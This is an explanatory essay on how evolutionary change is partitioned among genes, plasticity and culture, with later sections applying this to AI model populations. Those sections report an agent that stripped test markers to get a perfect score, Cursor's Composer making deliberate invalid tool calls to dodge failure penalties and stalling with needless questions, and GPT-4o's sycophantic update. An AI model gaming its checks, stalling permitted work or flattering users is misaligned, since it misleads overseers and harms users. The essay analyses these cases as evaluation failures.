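Δz̄ = cov(ω, z) + E_ω(Δz)

Here z̄ is the average trait value and ω is relative fitness, a parent's number of offspring divided by the population average. The covariance, or selection term, is positive when individuals with high trait values leave more offspring. The last term, the transmission term, is the average difference between parents and their offspring, weighted by the number of offspring.

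*Derivation of the Price equation*, a supplement to Govaert's guide, works through an invented population of five water flea genotypes. Their body sizes are 2.5, 2.4, 2.9, 2.6 and 3.0 (average 2.68), and they leave 6, 4, 8, 6 and 10 offspring, respectively. The larger genotypes tend to leave more offspring, which raises average size by 0.07. In four of the five genotypes, offspring are also slightly larger on average than their parents, which adds 0.11, for a total increase of 0.18.

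The 0.07 and the 0.11 don't separate evolution from everything else. The transmission term includes mutation, which is genetic, as well as plasticity if the offspring grow up in different conditions. Selection on a trait also doesn't guarantee that the trait evolves. In a population of red deer, Coulson and Tuljapurkar (2008) found that heavier newborns survived better, yet average birth weight stayed the same because parents produced offspring that were, on average, lighter than they themselves had been at birth.

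For organisms that reproduce asexually, researchers can apply the equation to whole lineages over many generations. If lineage j makes up a share qⱼ of the population at first and qⱼ′ later, and its average trait goes from zⱼ to zⱼ′, then

Δz̄ = Σ(qⱼ′ − qⱼ)zⱼ + Σqⱼ′(zⱼ′ − zⱼ)

The sum containing qⱼ′ − qⱼ is the effect of some lineages replacing others, and the remaining sum is the effect of change within lineages. Sexual species are harder to handle this way, because it is unclear how to assign an animal to a lineage when its parents belong to different ones.

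Ellner and colleagues combined the Price equation with the chain rule to split the trait's contribution into heritable and non-heritable parts. Their method therefore divides a change in X among evolution, non-heritable trait change and the environment. When they applied it to fish, birds and zooplankton, evolution's proportional contribution varied widely, even among variables responding to the same evolutionary change. How much evolution matters in guppies, for example, therefore depends on which of their effects is measured.

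They also found that evolution can matter a great deal when it opposes the environment's effect on a trait. If cold water stunts fish while selection favours genes for large size, the average fish may stay the same length, so evolution may matter most in cases where little change in the trait can be seen.

### Reaction norms

A reaction norm is the set of trait values that a genotype produces across a range of environments. Researchers measure it by raising the same genotype in each environment. Trait differences across environments within a genotype are plastic, and differences between genotypes raised in the same environment are genetic.

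Suppose that a pond had no fish in 1970 and many in 1980, and that researchers hatch water fleas from both years and raise each group with and without the smell of fish. Invented body lengths might be:

| Length (mm) | No fish smell | Fish smell |
|---|---|---|
| **1970 population** | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| **1980 population** | 2.7 | 2.3 |

Average length in the pond fell by 0.5 mm, from 2.8 to 2.3. The reaction-norm approach takes the older population as its reference point and finds three components:

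- Ancestral plasticity, the response the 1970 animals already had, accounts for −0.2 mm.
- Evolution of the average, measured without fish smell, accounts for −0.1 mm.
- Evolution of plasticity accounts for −0.2 mm, because the 1980 animals shrink by 0.4 mm in response to fish where their ancestors shrank by 0.2.

Averaging the same data over both orders, as in the growth-rate example, gives −0.2 mm for evolution and −0.3 mm for the environment. The evolved response to fish no longer appears separately, because half of it is counted as evolution and half as environment.

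Robby Stoks and colleagues did this experiment with 14 traits of a water flea population whose pond gained many fish and later lost most of them. They tested 12 clones from each of three periods. Evolution of plasticity contributed most when the fish arrived, and evolution of the average trait value contributed most when the fish declined. When the fish arrived, the components reinforced one another in some traits and opposed one another in others.

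In 2016 Lynn Govaert, Jelena Pantel and Luc De Meester compared the Price equation with reaction norms and combined the two. Each method mixes together something that another can separate:

| Method | Data needed | What it cannot separate |
|---|---|---|
| Geber method, as published in 2005 | Trait, environment and ecological variable over time | Evolution from plasticity |
| Price equation for lineages | Each lineage's share and trait value at both dates | Genetic change within lineages from plasticity |
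| Reaction norms | Average trait of the old and new populations in both environments | Replacement of lineages from genetic change within them |
| Price equation with reaction norms | Each lineage's share, and its trait value in both environments | Few of these processes, but few studies have the data |

### Sheep, deer and people

Biologists cannot breed most large wild mammals in controlled conditions, so they rely on long records of marked individuals. Imperial College London's *New link shown between genetics, climate change and population growth in sheep* (2007) describes how Fanie Pelletier and colleagues analysed such records for Soay sheep, a small wild breed on the Scottish archipelago of St Kilda. Differences in body size accounted for up to a fifth of population growth. But body size depends on climate and food as well as genes, so this figure estimates the effect of body size,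 not of evolution. Govaert's guide reports another analysis of the St Kilda sheep, which found that most of the change in their body mass was ecological.

The same caution applies to the work of Ezard, Cote and Pelletier, who used the Geber method on five populations of ungulates (hoofed mammals) in *Eco-evolutionary dynamics* (2009). The trait was birth weight, and the environmental variables included June rainfall and an index of vegetation. Birth weight contributed more than the environment to changes in annual growth in four of the five populations, though not significantly more. According to Govaert, this work raised the problem of treating a change in a trait as if it were evolution.

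Researchers can isolate the genetic part without breeding experiments by using an animal model, a statistical method that compares relatives to estimate each individual's breeding value, the inherited part of its trait. *Fluctuating effects of genetic and plastic changes in body mass* (Pigeon, Ezard and colleagues, 2017) applied this method to bighorn sheep on Ram Mountain in Canada, using records from 1975 to 2012. Changes in the ewes' body mass affected population growth about as much as changes in age structure or density. But most of the change in mass was not heritable, and evolution contributed little compared with the other factors.

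The gap between a trait's total effect and its genetic effect is narrower in people. Pelletier, Pigeon and colleagues (2017), in *Eco-evolutionary dynamics in a contemporary human population*, studied 108 years of family records. A woman's age at first birth explained 15.9% of the variation in individual contributions to population growth, and the genetic basis of that age explained 6.1%. Attributing the trait's whole effect to evolution would therefore overstate evolution's importance by a factor of 2.6.

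### Different methods, different answers

Estimates of breeding values can be wrong in ways that look like evolution. Van Benthem, Bruijning and colleagues, in *Disentangling evolutionary, plastic and demographic processes underlying trait dynamics*, showed this by simulating an animal whose body size depended on its genes, its food and its mother's size. They simulated 50 years, 100 times for each of four scenarios, with or without selection for size and with heritability of either about 0.5 or about 0.08. Food became scarcer after year ten. They then analysed the same data with four methods.

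All four methods detected selection where it was present, but only the animal model and the Geber method distinguished high heritability from low. The other two, an age-structured Price equation and a related population model, measured selection but not the genetic response to it.

The animal model also produced false evidence of evolution. With high heritability and no selection, the animals' genes for size did not change on average, but the model inferred a genetic decline of 0.0073 size units per year. This was about half as fast as the genetic increase it estimated when heritability was high and selection was present. Mothers were getting smaller as food ran short, and smaller mothers have smaller young. The model treated each mother's influence as constant, so it attributed the resulting decline in size to genes. Using the mother's current size instead removed most of the error.

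The mistake also affected the Geber method, which used the same breeding values. Its estimates of plasticity were mostly positive, whereas estimates based on the animals' actual genetic values were negative in every scenario.

Van Benthem and colleagues conclude that no method gives the "true" contributions, because these do not exist until a researcher chooses how to define them. Govaert similarly objects that the methods always produce a result, but one may divide a total of 4 into 2 + 2 and another into 1 + 3. I expect this to matter little when the interaction is small, as in the growth-rate example, where evolution's effect is between −0.15 and −0.20 whichever way one calculates it.

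Averaging can mislead when the interaction is large. Suppose that a growth rate stays at 0.50 if only the trait or only the environment changes, but rises to 0.80 if both do. Averaging assigns 0.15 each to evolution and ecology, although neither had any effect alone. Reporting an interaction of 0.30 would be more informative.

Govaert, Pantel and De Meester reanalysed an experiment in which two species of water flea and their hybrid competed at four food levels. Using the Price equation, they attributed the change in the water fleas' age at first reproduction mainly to one species replacing another. The combined method showed that in some treatments much of this effect was an interaction between the replacement of species and the replacement of clones within them.

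### Missing traits and the choice of dates

Even a method that separates genes from plasticity perfectly can account only for the traits that researchers measured. For the Wisconsin water fleas, for example, a prediction from the measured traits would have got the direction of the change in population growth wrong. Einum and colleagues suggest that an unmeasured trait, such as offspring quality, may also have changed.

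Measuring the ecological variable directly avoids this problem. If researchers grow the old and new clones in both environments and record their growth rates, the result reflects the effects of every trait that evolved. Pantel and colleagues did this in outdoor tanks and found that water fleas' adaptation to fish or to water plants affected the surrounding plankton community about as much as adding the fish or plants did. But researchers cannot tell from such an experiment which traits were responsible.

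The result also depends on which dates researchers compare. In the bighorn sheep, evolution's contribution increased with the length of the period, because small genetic changes accumulated while other influences fluctuated. For a trait that fluctuates, a longer period can have the opposite effect. If evolution raises a growth rate by 0.1 one year and lowers it by 0.1 the next, its average yearly effect is 0.1 in size, but its net effect over the two years is zero. The graph that Schoener reprints shows that Hairston and colleagues calculated the finches' contributions year by year. Their factor of 2.2 therefore describes yearly changes, and there is no reason to expect the same figure over three decades.

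Counting all types together can hide changes in the same way. In the cryptic cycles that Yoshida and colleagues described, gains in one type of prey offset losses in another.

### A share is not a feedback

The chain rule uses the speeds at which the trait and the environment change, but does not identify what caused either change. In the finches, changes in rainfall alter the seeds, the seeds select for different beaks, and beaks affect population growth. All of that could happen, and the estimate would still be 2.2, whether or not the birds affect the seeds.

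In such a case, Fronhofer and colleagues explain, a feedback would mean that birds select for better-protected seeds, the seeds select for different beaks, and the new beaks alter selection on the plants again. Researchers would therefore also need to measure how much of the change in selection came from the population's own effect on its surroundings.

A contribution of zero does not rule out a feedback either. At a stable equilibrium, neither the trait nor the environment changes, so both contributions are zero, even if a strong feedback maintains the equilibrium.

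### The data needed for AI agents

Researchers could use the same partition on AI agents. Suppose that a company replaces one model with another, and that the share of tasks its agents complete rises from 60% to 66%. The tasks, tools and users have changed too. To find out how much the new model contributed, the company would need the behaviour of both models under both sets of conditions. With invented figures:

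| Tasks completed | Old conditions of use | New conditions of use |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model** | 60% | 50% |
| **New model** | 75% | 66% |

The change of model added 15.5 percentage points on average, and the change in conditions took away 9.5, leaving a net rise of 6. Someone who saw only the net rise would have underestimated how much the new model helped and missed that the work had become harder.

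The 60% and the 66% come from ordinary records. Measuring the 50% requires a working copy of the old model, along with the instructions, tools and stored memory it used. This copy serves the same purpose as the frozen bacteria and dormant eggs in earlier experiments. Outsiders cannot test a retired model unless its developer has kept it available. A simpler option is to run both models for a while after the new release and randomly assign users to them.

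The 75% figure is harder to get because someone has to recreate the old conditions. Replaying old requests recreates the tasks but not the conversations, since a user who got a different answer would have asked a different next question. If the agents also deal with other agents, those would have to be the old versions too.

Because agents can adapt during deployment, researchers also need to compare a fresh copy of each model with one that has been in use. Otherwise, they would count what an agent learned during deployment as a difference between models, which is the same error as counting plasticity as evolution.

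When several versions run side by side, the Price equation for lineages applies. Suppose that version A completes 60% of its tasks and version B 80%, that B's share of the running copies rises from 20% to 50%, and that an update lowers B's success rate to 78%. The average success rate rises from 64% to 69%. The shift towards B adds 6 percentage points and the update subtracts 1. Researchers would need each version's success rate and number of running copies at both dates to calculate this, and a benchmark score for each model would not supply those numbers.

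## Inheritance through two channels: genes and culture, weights and context

The methods in the last section divide a change in a trait between genes and everything else. But some non-genetic differences also pass from one generation to the next. A child can learn from a parent how to milk goats and later teach their own children. Biologists use "culture" to mean information that individuals learn from one another, and "gene–culture coevolution" to mean the combined change of genes and culture.

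Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman published influential models of this process in 1973 and 1976. They considered a skill that people with some genotypes learn more easily than others (Fogarty and Otto 2024, *Signatures of selection with cultural interference*). Selection for the skill could change gene frequencies even though it did not act on the genes directly. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson began publishing on the subject in 1976. According to *Historicizing the liberal antiracism of Cultural Evolution*, they wanted the simplest possible mathematical models of how genes and culture interact, and thought it too early to assume that the two conflict.

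Genes pass from parents to offspring once, at conception. People can learn cultural practices from their parents (vertical transmission), unrelated older people (oblique) or peers (horizontal), and can change those practices many times in a lifetime. *The reach of gene–culture coevolution in animals* notes that habits learned from peers can change quickly, while those learned from parents can be very stable.

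*Cultural Evolutionary Tipping Points in the Storage and Transmission of Information* describes two ways that genetic and cultural inheritance affect each other. A person's genes can influence what that person learns, and the spread of a learned practice can change selection on genes.

### A model with one gene and one practice

Let p be the share of people who carry a particular version of a gene, called an allele, and x the share who follow a practice such as drinking milk. A minimal model is

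dp/dt = p(1 − p)(sx − k)

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(b + gp)

Here s is the advantage the allele gives people who follow the practice, and k is the disadvantage it imposes on every carrier. The practice spreads by copying at rate b among people without the allele, and g is how much more readily carriers take it up. In the model, each person has one copy of the gene, and people change practices often enough to keep the gene and the practice from becoming closely associated.

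The allele spreads only when x is greater than k/s. If its harm to fitness is a quarter of its benefit, more than a quarter of people must follow the practice before the allele can spread.

The gene and the practice can change at very different speeds. If b is 0.1 per year and g is zero, the practice rises from 1% of people to 99% in 92 years. *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians* estimates an advantage of 0.0194 per generation for the allele that lets most European adults digest milk. If generations last 28 years, everyone follows the practice and there is no offsetting disadvantage, an allele with that advantage needs about 6,600 years to rise from 1% to half the population.

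If g is zero, culture affects genes but not the reverse, so there is no feedback. If people without the allele tend to give up the practice (b is negative), carriers tend to adopt it (b + g is positive), and the allele has some harmful effect, the practice and the allele die out when both are rare but persist when both are common. The feedback can lead to either outcome but cannot produce cycles, because the practice and the allele each help the other spread.

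A practice can also change selection by changing the environment. Fogarty and Otto describe how slash-and-burn farming created standing water, which brought people into contact with more malaria-carrying mosquitoes. This favoured people with one copy of the sickle-cell allele, who have some resistance to malaria, even though two copies often cause anaemia.

### Dairying and lactase persistence

Most people produce less lactase, the enzyme that digests the milk sugar lactose, after early childhood. In some populations, most adults keep producing it, a trait called lactase persistence. The traditional explanation is a feedback in which milk gave people with the trait more food, they left more children, and communities with more of them came to rely more on milk. *The Origins of Lactase Persistence in Europe* (Itan, Powell and colleagues, 2009) noted that the main European allele for the trait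 was very rare or absent among central Europe's early farmers, and that it would probably have given no advantage without fresh milk.

Evershed and colleagues (2022), in *Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe*, tested how well milk use explains the spread of the lactase persistence allele. They collected data on 6,899 animal-fat residues in pottery from 554 sites, dating from 7000 BC to AD 1500, and used carbon isotopes to identify milk fat. Early farmers used milk across most of Europe, with Greece a notable exception. The oldest known carrier of the allele lived around 4700–4600 BC, but the allele did not reach appreciable frequencies until about 2000 BC.

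This delay is not strong evidence against the traditional explanation, because even with a constant advantage of 0.0194 per generation, an allele takes about 3,300 years to rise from 0.1% to 1%.

The stronger evidence comes from comparing models of selection. A model in which the strength of selection at each place and time depended on the share of residues that came from milk explained the allele's history no better than a model with constant selection. Evershed and colleagues used simulations to check that their method could have detected a link with milk use if there were one.

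They also found that among living people in the UK Biobank, a large health study, about 92% of those without lactase persistence drank cow's milk, compared with 93% of those with it. The allele had no meaningful effect on how long people lived or how many children they had. This suggests that g in the model above is close to zero, at least in modern Britain. Lactase persistence is therefore better evidence that culture can affect genes than that the two form a feedback loop.

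Evershed and colleagues propose that milk became dangerous to people without the allele when they were starving or ill. Diarrhoea caused by lactose is usually a nuisance but can kill someone who is severely malnourished, and infections make the loss of fluid worse. They used swings in population size as a proxy for famine and settlement density as a proxy for exposure to disease. The allele data were 689 times more probable if selection followed population swings than if it was constant, and 284 times more probable if it followed settlement density.

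These ratios do not establish famine or disease as the cause. Sunlight also explained the data better than constant selection, and Evershed and colleagues warn that its better fit could reflect other differences between north and south. But the results fit a simple extension of the model in which selection is proportional to sxh, where h measures how harsh conditions are. Without milk (x = 0) there is no selection for the allele, but once milk is widely used, changes in h can matter more than further changes in x.

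If this explanation is right, population size also mattered, because farming supported denser settlements, where disease spread more easily and strengthened selection for the allele.

Researchers still disagree about the dates. *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians* dates the start of the allele's rise to about 6,000 years ago and finds that nearby DNA variants began to rise earlier. *Leveraging ancient DNA to uncover signals of natural selection in Europe* argues that the allele was absent from Europe until herders from the Eurasian steppe arrived in the Bronze Age, and detects selection only in the historical period. A test for selection may miss an allele while it is still rare, which could explain part of the disagreement.

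Elsewhere, dairying did not always lead to selection for lactase persistence. *Revisiting the Evolution of Lactase Persistence*, which examines about 8,000 South Asian genomes, finds that ancestry from steppe herders explains almost all of the trait's frequency in most groups. The exceptions are two herding peoples, the Toda and the Gujjar, in whom the allele is unexpectedly common. *Precision nutrition across climates* notes that Central Asian herders consume a lot of dairy but generally lack the trait.

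### How fast culture changes

In *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, Perreault (2012) compared 573 measured rates of change in technologies, such as stone points, pots and houses, with 503 in animals' bodies. Each rate described a change in a single dimension, like length or thickness.

| Time between measurements | Typical change in technologies | Typical change in animals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.2% | 1.4% |
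| 1,000 years | 42% | 6% |

Culture therefore changed faster, but over a single year the difference was small. As with the evolutionary rates described earlier, both kinds of change looked slower when measured over longer periods. On a logarithmic scale, technologies changed only about 16 times as much in 1,000 years as in one year, and animals about four times as much.

The comparison may understate how fast culture can change. When artefacts change abruptly, archaeologists often cannot tell whether people adopted a new style or new people moved in, so the fastest changes are probably missing from the data. But some technologies are very stable, such as Japanese swordmaking, which has followed essentially the same steps for nearly 700 years. Perreault also cautions that the results may not apply to social norms or institutions.

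### When culture speeds up, replaces or blocks genetic change

A cultural practice can speed up genetic change if it lasts long enough for selection to act. A practice that gives an allele a 2% advantage per generation but disappears after two generations raises the ratio of carriers to non-carriers by only about 4%, and the next practice may reverse that increase. As with other short-term fluctuations, genetic change depends mainly on the average effect of these practices over the long run.

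Culture can also make genetic change unnecessary. *The fundamentals of cultural adaptation* raises the possibility that people often adapt to a new environment through culture long before their genes adapt. Callaway (2022) notes in *How Humans’ Ability to Digest Milk Evolved from Famine and Disease* that dairying is widespread on the Mongolian steppe even though lactose tolerance has never been common there. One reason may be that fermentation removes some of the lactose from milk.

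Fogarty and Otto show how culture can block a useful allele even when the allele is equally useful to everyone. If children usually learn from whichever parent is genetically more like them, a useful new allele that first appears in someone with a harmful practice may stay linked to that practice for generations and die out as a result. In their model, this kind of learning always makes a useful allele less likely to spread. If carriers of the allele instead tend to prefer the better practice, the allele becomes more likely to spread.

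For the same reason, an allele that has no effect can become common because its carriers share a successful practice. The genome then shows a pattern like the one left by selection on the gene itself. If children tend to learn from the parent who is genetically more similar to them, this effect is strong only if they almost always do so.

### Weights and context in AI systems

AI systems can also inherit through more than one channel:

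| Channel | What it passes on | Closest biological equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | What a model gains from training, fine-tuning or distillation | Genes |
| Context | Prompts, stored memories and skill libraries | Culture |
| Logs of use | Records of earlier agents' behaviour, which developers add to training data | None in ordinary genetics |

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, usually on narrower data. Distillation trains one model to imitate another's outputs. It resembles teaching more than biological reproduction, but what the new model learns ends up in its weights.

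*Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that improves through changes to its context while the model's weights stay the same. An agent attempts a set of tasks, and a language model turns its experience into short written entries covering facts about the environment, rules for making decisions, sequences of steps and reusable skills. One entry records that a sink basin can clean an object without the agent turning on the tap. The system adds relevant entries to the agent's prompt in later tasks.

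Each entry has a score, (c + 1)/(u + 2), where u is the number of tasks in which agents have used it and c is the number of those tasks that succeeded. A new entry starts at 0.5, and one used in eight tasks, seven of them successful, scores 0.8. The system deletes entries that keep scoring badly. An entry gets credit for every successful task it is used in, even if the entry didn't help, so a useless entry can survive when agents use it alongside useful ones, much as a neutral allele can spread with a successful cultural practice.

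On ALFWorld, a test with 134 simulated household tasks, the success rate rose from 75.4% to 86.6% with the first version of the library and to 96.3% with the best version. The last figure may be slightly too high, because Zhu and colleagues picked the best of several rounds by its results on the same test.

They also combined the library with other ways of prompting the same model:

| Prompting method | Success without the library | Success with the best library |
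|---|---|---|
| ReflAct | 82.1% | 93.3% |
| ReAct | 75.4% | 96.3% |
| Plan-and-Act | 73.1% | 97.8% |
| NoThinking | 73.1% | 92.5% |

ReflAct was the best of these methods without the library, but Plan-and-Act was the best with it. This is the AI equivalent of a cultural practice changing which gene is most useful. The two methods were only six tasks apart with the library, so the new ranking is uncertain, and the methods differ in their prompts, not their weights. But a developer who compared two models without the library they would be used with could similarly choose the worse one.

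A good skill library could also replace a change in weights, because a developer may see little reason to retrain a model that already does the job. It could instead lead to a change in weights. Zhu and colleagues mention two systems that combine the channels. SkillRL alternates between training a model and improving its skill library, and SGSD uses a record of skills and mistakes to train the model.

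### Darwinian, Lamarckian and agent-directed adaptation

In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) compare how quickly a population can adapt with different kinds of inheritance. In their model, each individual chooses one of two actions, and only those who choose the right one reproduce. The first action is right with probability p in each generation, and a fraction f of a lineage chooses it.

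A lineage grows fastest in the long run when f equals p. If everyone chose the same action, the whole lineage would die out the first time that action was wrong. Lo and Zhao call the growth lost by choosing any other f growth regret:

R = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If p is 0.6 and f is 0.4, the regret is 0.081, so the lineage typically grows about 8% less per generation than it could.

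Lo and Zhao suppose that p suddenly changes. A small adapted lineage already behaves in the best way for the new conditions, while everyone else still behaves in the old way. They compare three mechanisms:

- **Darwinian:** Behaviour is fixed within each lineage, so the population adapts only as the adapted lineage replaces the other.
- **Lamarckian:** The other lineage also learns. In each generation it closes a fraction λ of the gap between its behaviour and the best behaviour, and its descendants inherit the improvement.
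- **Agent-directed:** Before learning, the other lineage also creates several variants of itself and keeps the one that an evaluator rates best. The agent decides how many variants to create.

In one simulation, p rose from 0.4 to 0.6, the adapted lineage began as one in 10,000 individuals, and λ was 0.1. Regret fell to 1% of its initial value in about 145 generations with Darwinian adaptation, 22 with Lamarckian and 6.2 with agent-directed adaptation, even with only one variant per generation.

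This ranking holds in the long run if learning is effective enough, specifically if λ > 1 − e^(−Δ), where Δ is the initial regret of the unadapted lineage. In the simulation, λ must be above 0.078. When λ was 0.01, Lamarckian adaptation took 223 generations, longer than Darwinian adaptation. This is another way learning can hold back selection, because slow learning reduces the adapted lineage's advantage and slows its spread, while the learners themselves take a long time to adapt.

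The advantage of agent-directed over Lamarckian adaptation is less informative because it follows almost directly from the assumptions. Every variant moves at least slightly towards the evaluator's target, so when the target is right, an extra search can only help. Counting generations also ignores the cost of search, which Lo and Zhao analyse separately. They find that an agent minimising total cost should create only a limited number of variants.

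Lo and Zhao's most important result for AI safety is that when an evaluator has the wrong target, the agent moves towards that target, and creating more variants gets it there faster. The agent's score keeps improving, but its true regret never falls to zero. They give the example of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system whose agents rewrite their own code. One agent got a perfect score on a test for made-up tool use by removing the markers that the test relied on.

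Natural selection can eventually correct the population, because it depends on actual success rather than the evaluator's rating. But this can be very slow when the target is only slightly wrong. Suppose the best behaviour is 0.6 but the evaluator's target is 0.55. By Lo and Zhao's formula, the correctly adapted lineage would need about 1,800 generations to grow from one in 10,000 individuals to half the population. In an AI population, even this slow correction would happen only if a better-behaved lineage existed and someone chose between lineages by their real results. If developers use the same flawed evaluation to decide which models to keep, the correction may never happen.

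### Where the analogy breaks down

AI developers decide which weights, memories and data the next model gets, whereas nobody decides which genes a child inherits. Developers can discard a useful memory to protect users' privacy, or bring back a retired model. The number of running copies therefore partly reflects their decisions, which makes it a less reliable sign of how well a model performs than reproduction is of biological fitness.

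AI agents can also make exact copies of what they have acquired. A person has to learn a skill before passing it on, but a company can give the same skill library to every agent at once. In the two-channel model, x would then jump from near zero to one, with no gradual spread during which anyone could notice a problem. However, exact copying does not guarantee the same behaviour, because models may differ in how they respond to the same text.

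Agents do not always copy exactly. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) simulated language-model agents sharing a limited resource and gave them written descriptions of how their peers were doing. The agents then adjusted their own behaviour instead of copying another agent's settings. This is closer to human social learning, and it leaves more room for errors and new ideas.

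Separate AI lineages can also merge. In *Nature-Inspired Population-Based Evolution of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) work with populations of up to 40 models. They combine the weights of different parent models, add small random changes, favour the best performers and pass on what the parents have learned. Sexual reproduction also combines parents, but there are only two, normally of the same species, and each contributes about half of the offspring's genes. Developers can combine more than two models in any proportion. Merging makes the Price equation for lineages as hard to apply to these models as to sexual species.

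## How fast AI populations adapt and turn over

How much each channel of inheritance matters depends partly on how fast it changes compared with how long models stay in use. These times range from a few turns of conversation to several years. Researchers and companies have measured most of them, but usually on different systems, so comparisons are rough.

### Within and between sessions

An agent's behaviour can change during a single conversation while its weights stay the same. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which models strayed significantly from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. One proposed cause is that the instructions influence the model less as the conversation grows.

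How far a model drifts from its usual assistant-like state depends on the subject of the conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of several domains and tracked the models' internal activity. The models drifted furthest in conversations about therapy and philosophy, and only slightly in coding and writing.

In the long coding sessions of *ContextEcho* (2026), some models drifted almost at once, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. When a session gets too long, the software compacts its context by replacing earlier text with shorter text. Across 169 compactions, the average change in drift was close to zero, so drift can last as long as the session does.

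Stored memory can carry a change into the next session, however much later that starts. There is less evidence on how quickly agents improve this way. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* reported little sign that models got better at a complex board game by playing it repeatedly. But a skill library built by Zhu and colleagues did improve an agent's results on household tasks, so the speed probably depends on the task and the memory system.

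### Retraining on live use

Most developers train on data they have already collected and release a named model every few months. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, updates its models' weights much more often. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how the company retrains Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day.

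In a simplified version of Tab's reward, a suggestion scores 0.75 if the user accepts it and −0.25 if the user rejects it. Showing nothing scores zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected score for making a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Training therefore favours suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to deploy a new checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) and collect data for the next step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

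Cursor later applied the method to Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, report a new checkpoint as often as every five hours. Each cycle has five steps:

1. Users work with the current checkpoint, and Cursor collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from their sessions.
2. Cursor converts the users' responses into rewards.
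3. Training adjusts the weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests to check that it has not become worse.
5. If the results are good, Cursor gives the checkpoint to users, and the cycle starts again.

Users typically respond within an hour of a suggested edit. In Cursor's A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on different groups of users, Composer's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often after retraining, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. So although the model can change every five hours, the change over many cycles may still be small.

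Cursor's training of Composer twice rewarded the wrong behaviour. In one case, Cursor at first discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, such as a faulty request to read a file or run a command. An invalid call therefore avoided the penalty for failing a task, and Composer began to make them deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

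The other failure was that Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it did not write or for asking too many questions. Suppose that a good edit scores 1, a bad edit scores −1 and a question scores 0. An edit with a 40% chance of being good has an expected score of −0.2, so asking a question is the better choice even if the request was perfectly clear. The developers noticed through monitoring that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward function to stabilise it, but they do not give the new formula.

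Part of this process is clearly a loop. Users respond to the model's behaviour, and their responses train the next model, which users then respond to in turn. The two repairs add another connection, because a change in Composer's behaviour led the developers to change what training favoured.

Jackson and colleagues do not report on the ecological half of the loop, meaning whether Composer changed how programmers work or how many people used it, and whether such changes affected later rewards. The account is also the company's description of its own product, and it does not include the underlying data.

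Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating harder to get away with, because cheating is less likely to satisfy people trying to finish their work than to pass a benchmark. That is plausible for code, which often visibly fails, but less convincing where users like the behaviour that is causing the problem.

### An update that lasted four days

OpenAI had this problem in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, then a model used in ChatGPT, too eager to please. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the sycophantic model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

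The update reached users on 24 and 25 April. OpenAI monitored it for two days, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a version that lasted a few days could have affected many of them.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update.

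Users' preference for agreeable answers probably influenced both the training and the test that helped decide the launch. This resembles the danger in Lo and Zhao's model, where a flawed evaluator speeds up adaptation towards the wrong target.

OpenAI also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user can rate an answer within seconds, but the harm from months of flattery appears much later. Frequent retraining has to rely on signals that arrive quickly, so it can miss slow effects. Cursor expects feedback to become less frequent as its agents take on longer tasks, although users will then be judging a finished result.

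### New releases and switching

Ordinary updates are slower than either of these cases. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets each current model's earliest retirement date a year after its release. Those dates imply that Anthropic released five versions of its Opus model between February and September 2026, at intervals of 42 to 70 days.

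Epoch AI, a research organisation, measures how long each model remains the most capable on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks. As of July 2026, 17 models had taken the lead since GPT-4, and the median time in the lead was about seven weeks. GPT-4 led for 352 days, and no later model had led for more than 98.

The seven-week figure measures how long models lead a ranking, not how long people use them. It also counts any increase in the top score, however small, as a change of leader. In Epoch's data, for example, GPT-5.5 Pro led Claude Fable 5 by only 0.29 points, although the uncertainty range for each score was more than 11 points wide. If Epoch had counted only statistically significant increases, several leads would have been longer.

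Data on actual use come mostly from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of models. According to *Demand for LLMs* (2025), use of a new model there jumps after its release and stabilises within a few weeks. The effect on other models varies. A new Claude Sonnet model mainly replaced earlier Sonnet models, whereas use of Gemini 2.0 Flash grew rapidly without a matching drop in the use of its rivals.

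Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic. Most groups of new users soon stopped using a model, but some early groups stayed. About 40% of people who began using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June were still active five months later. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that these models were the first to solve a problem those users had. Early adopters may also be more committed users than people who arrive later.

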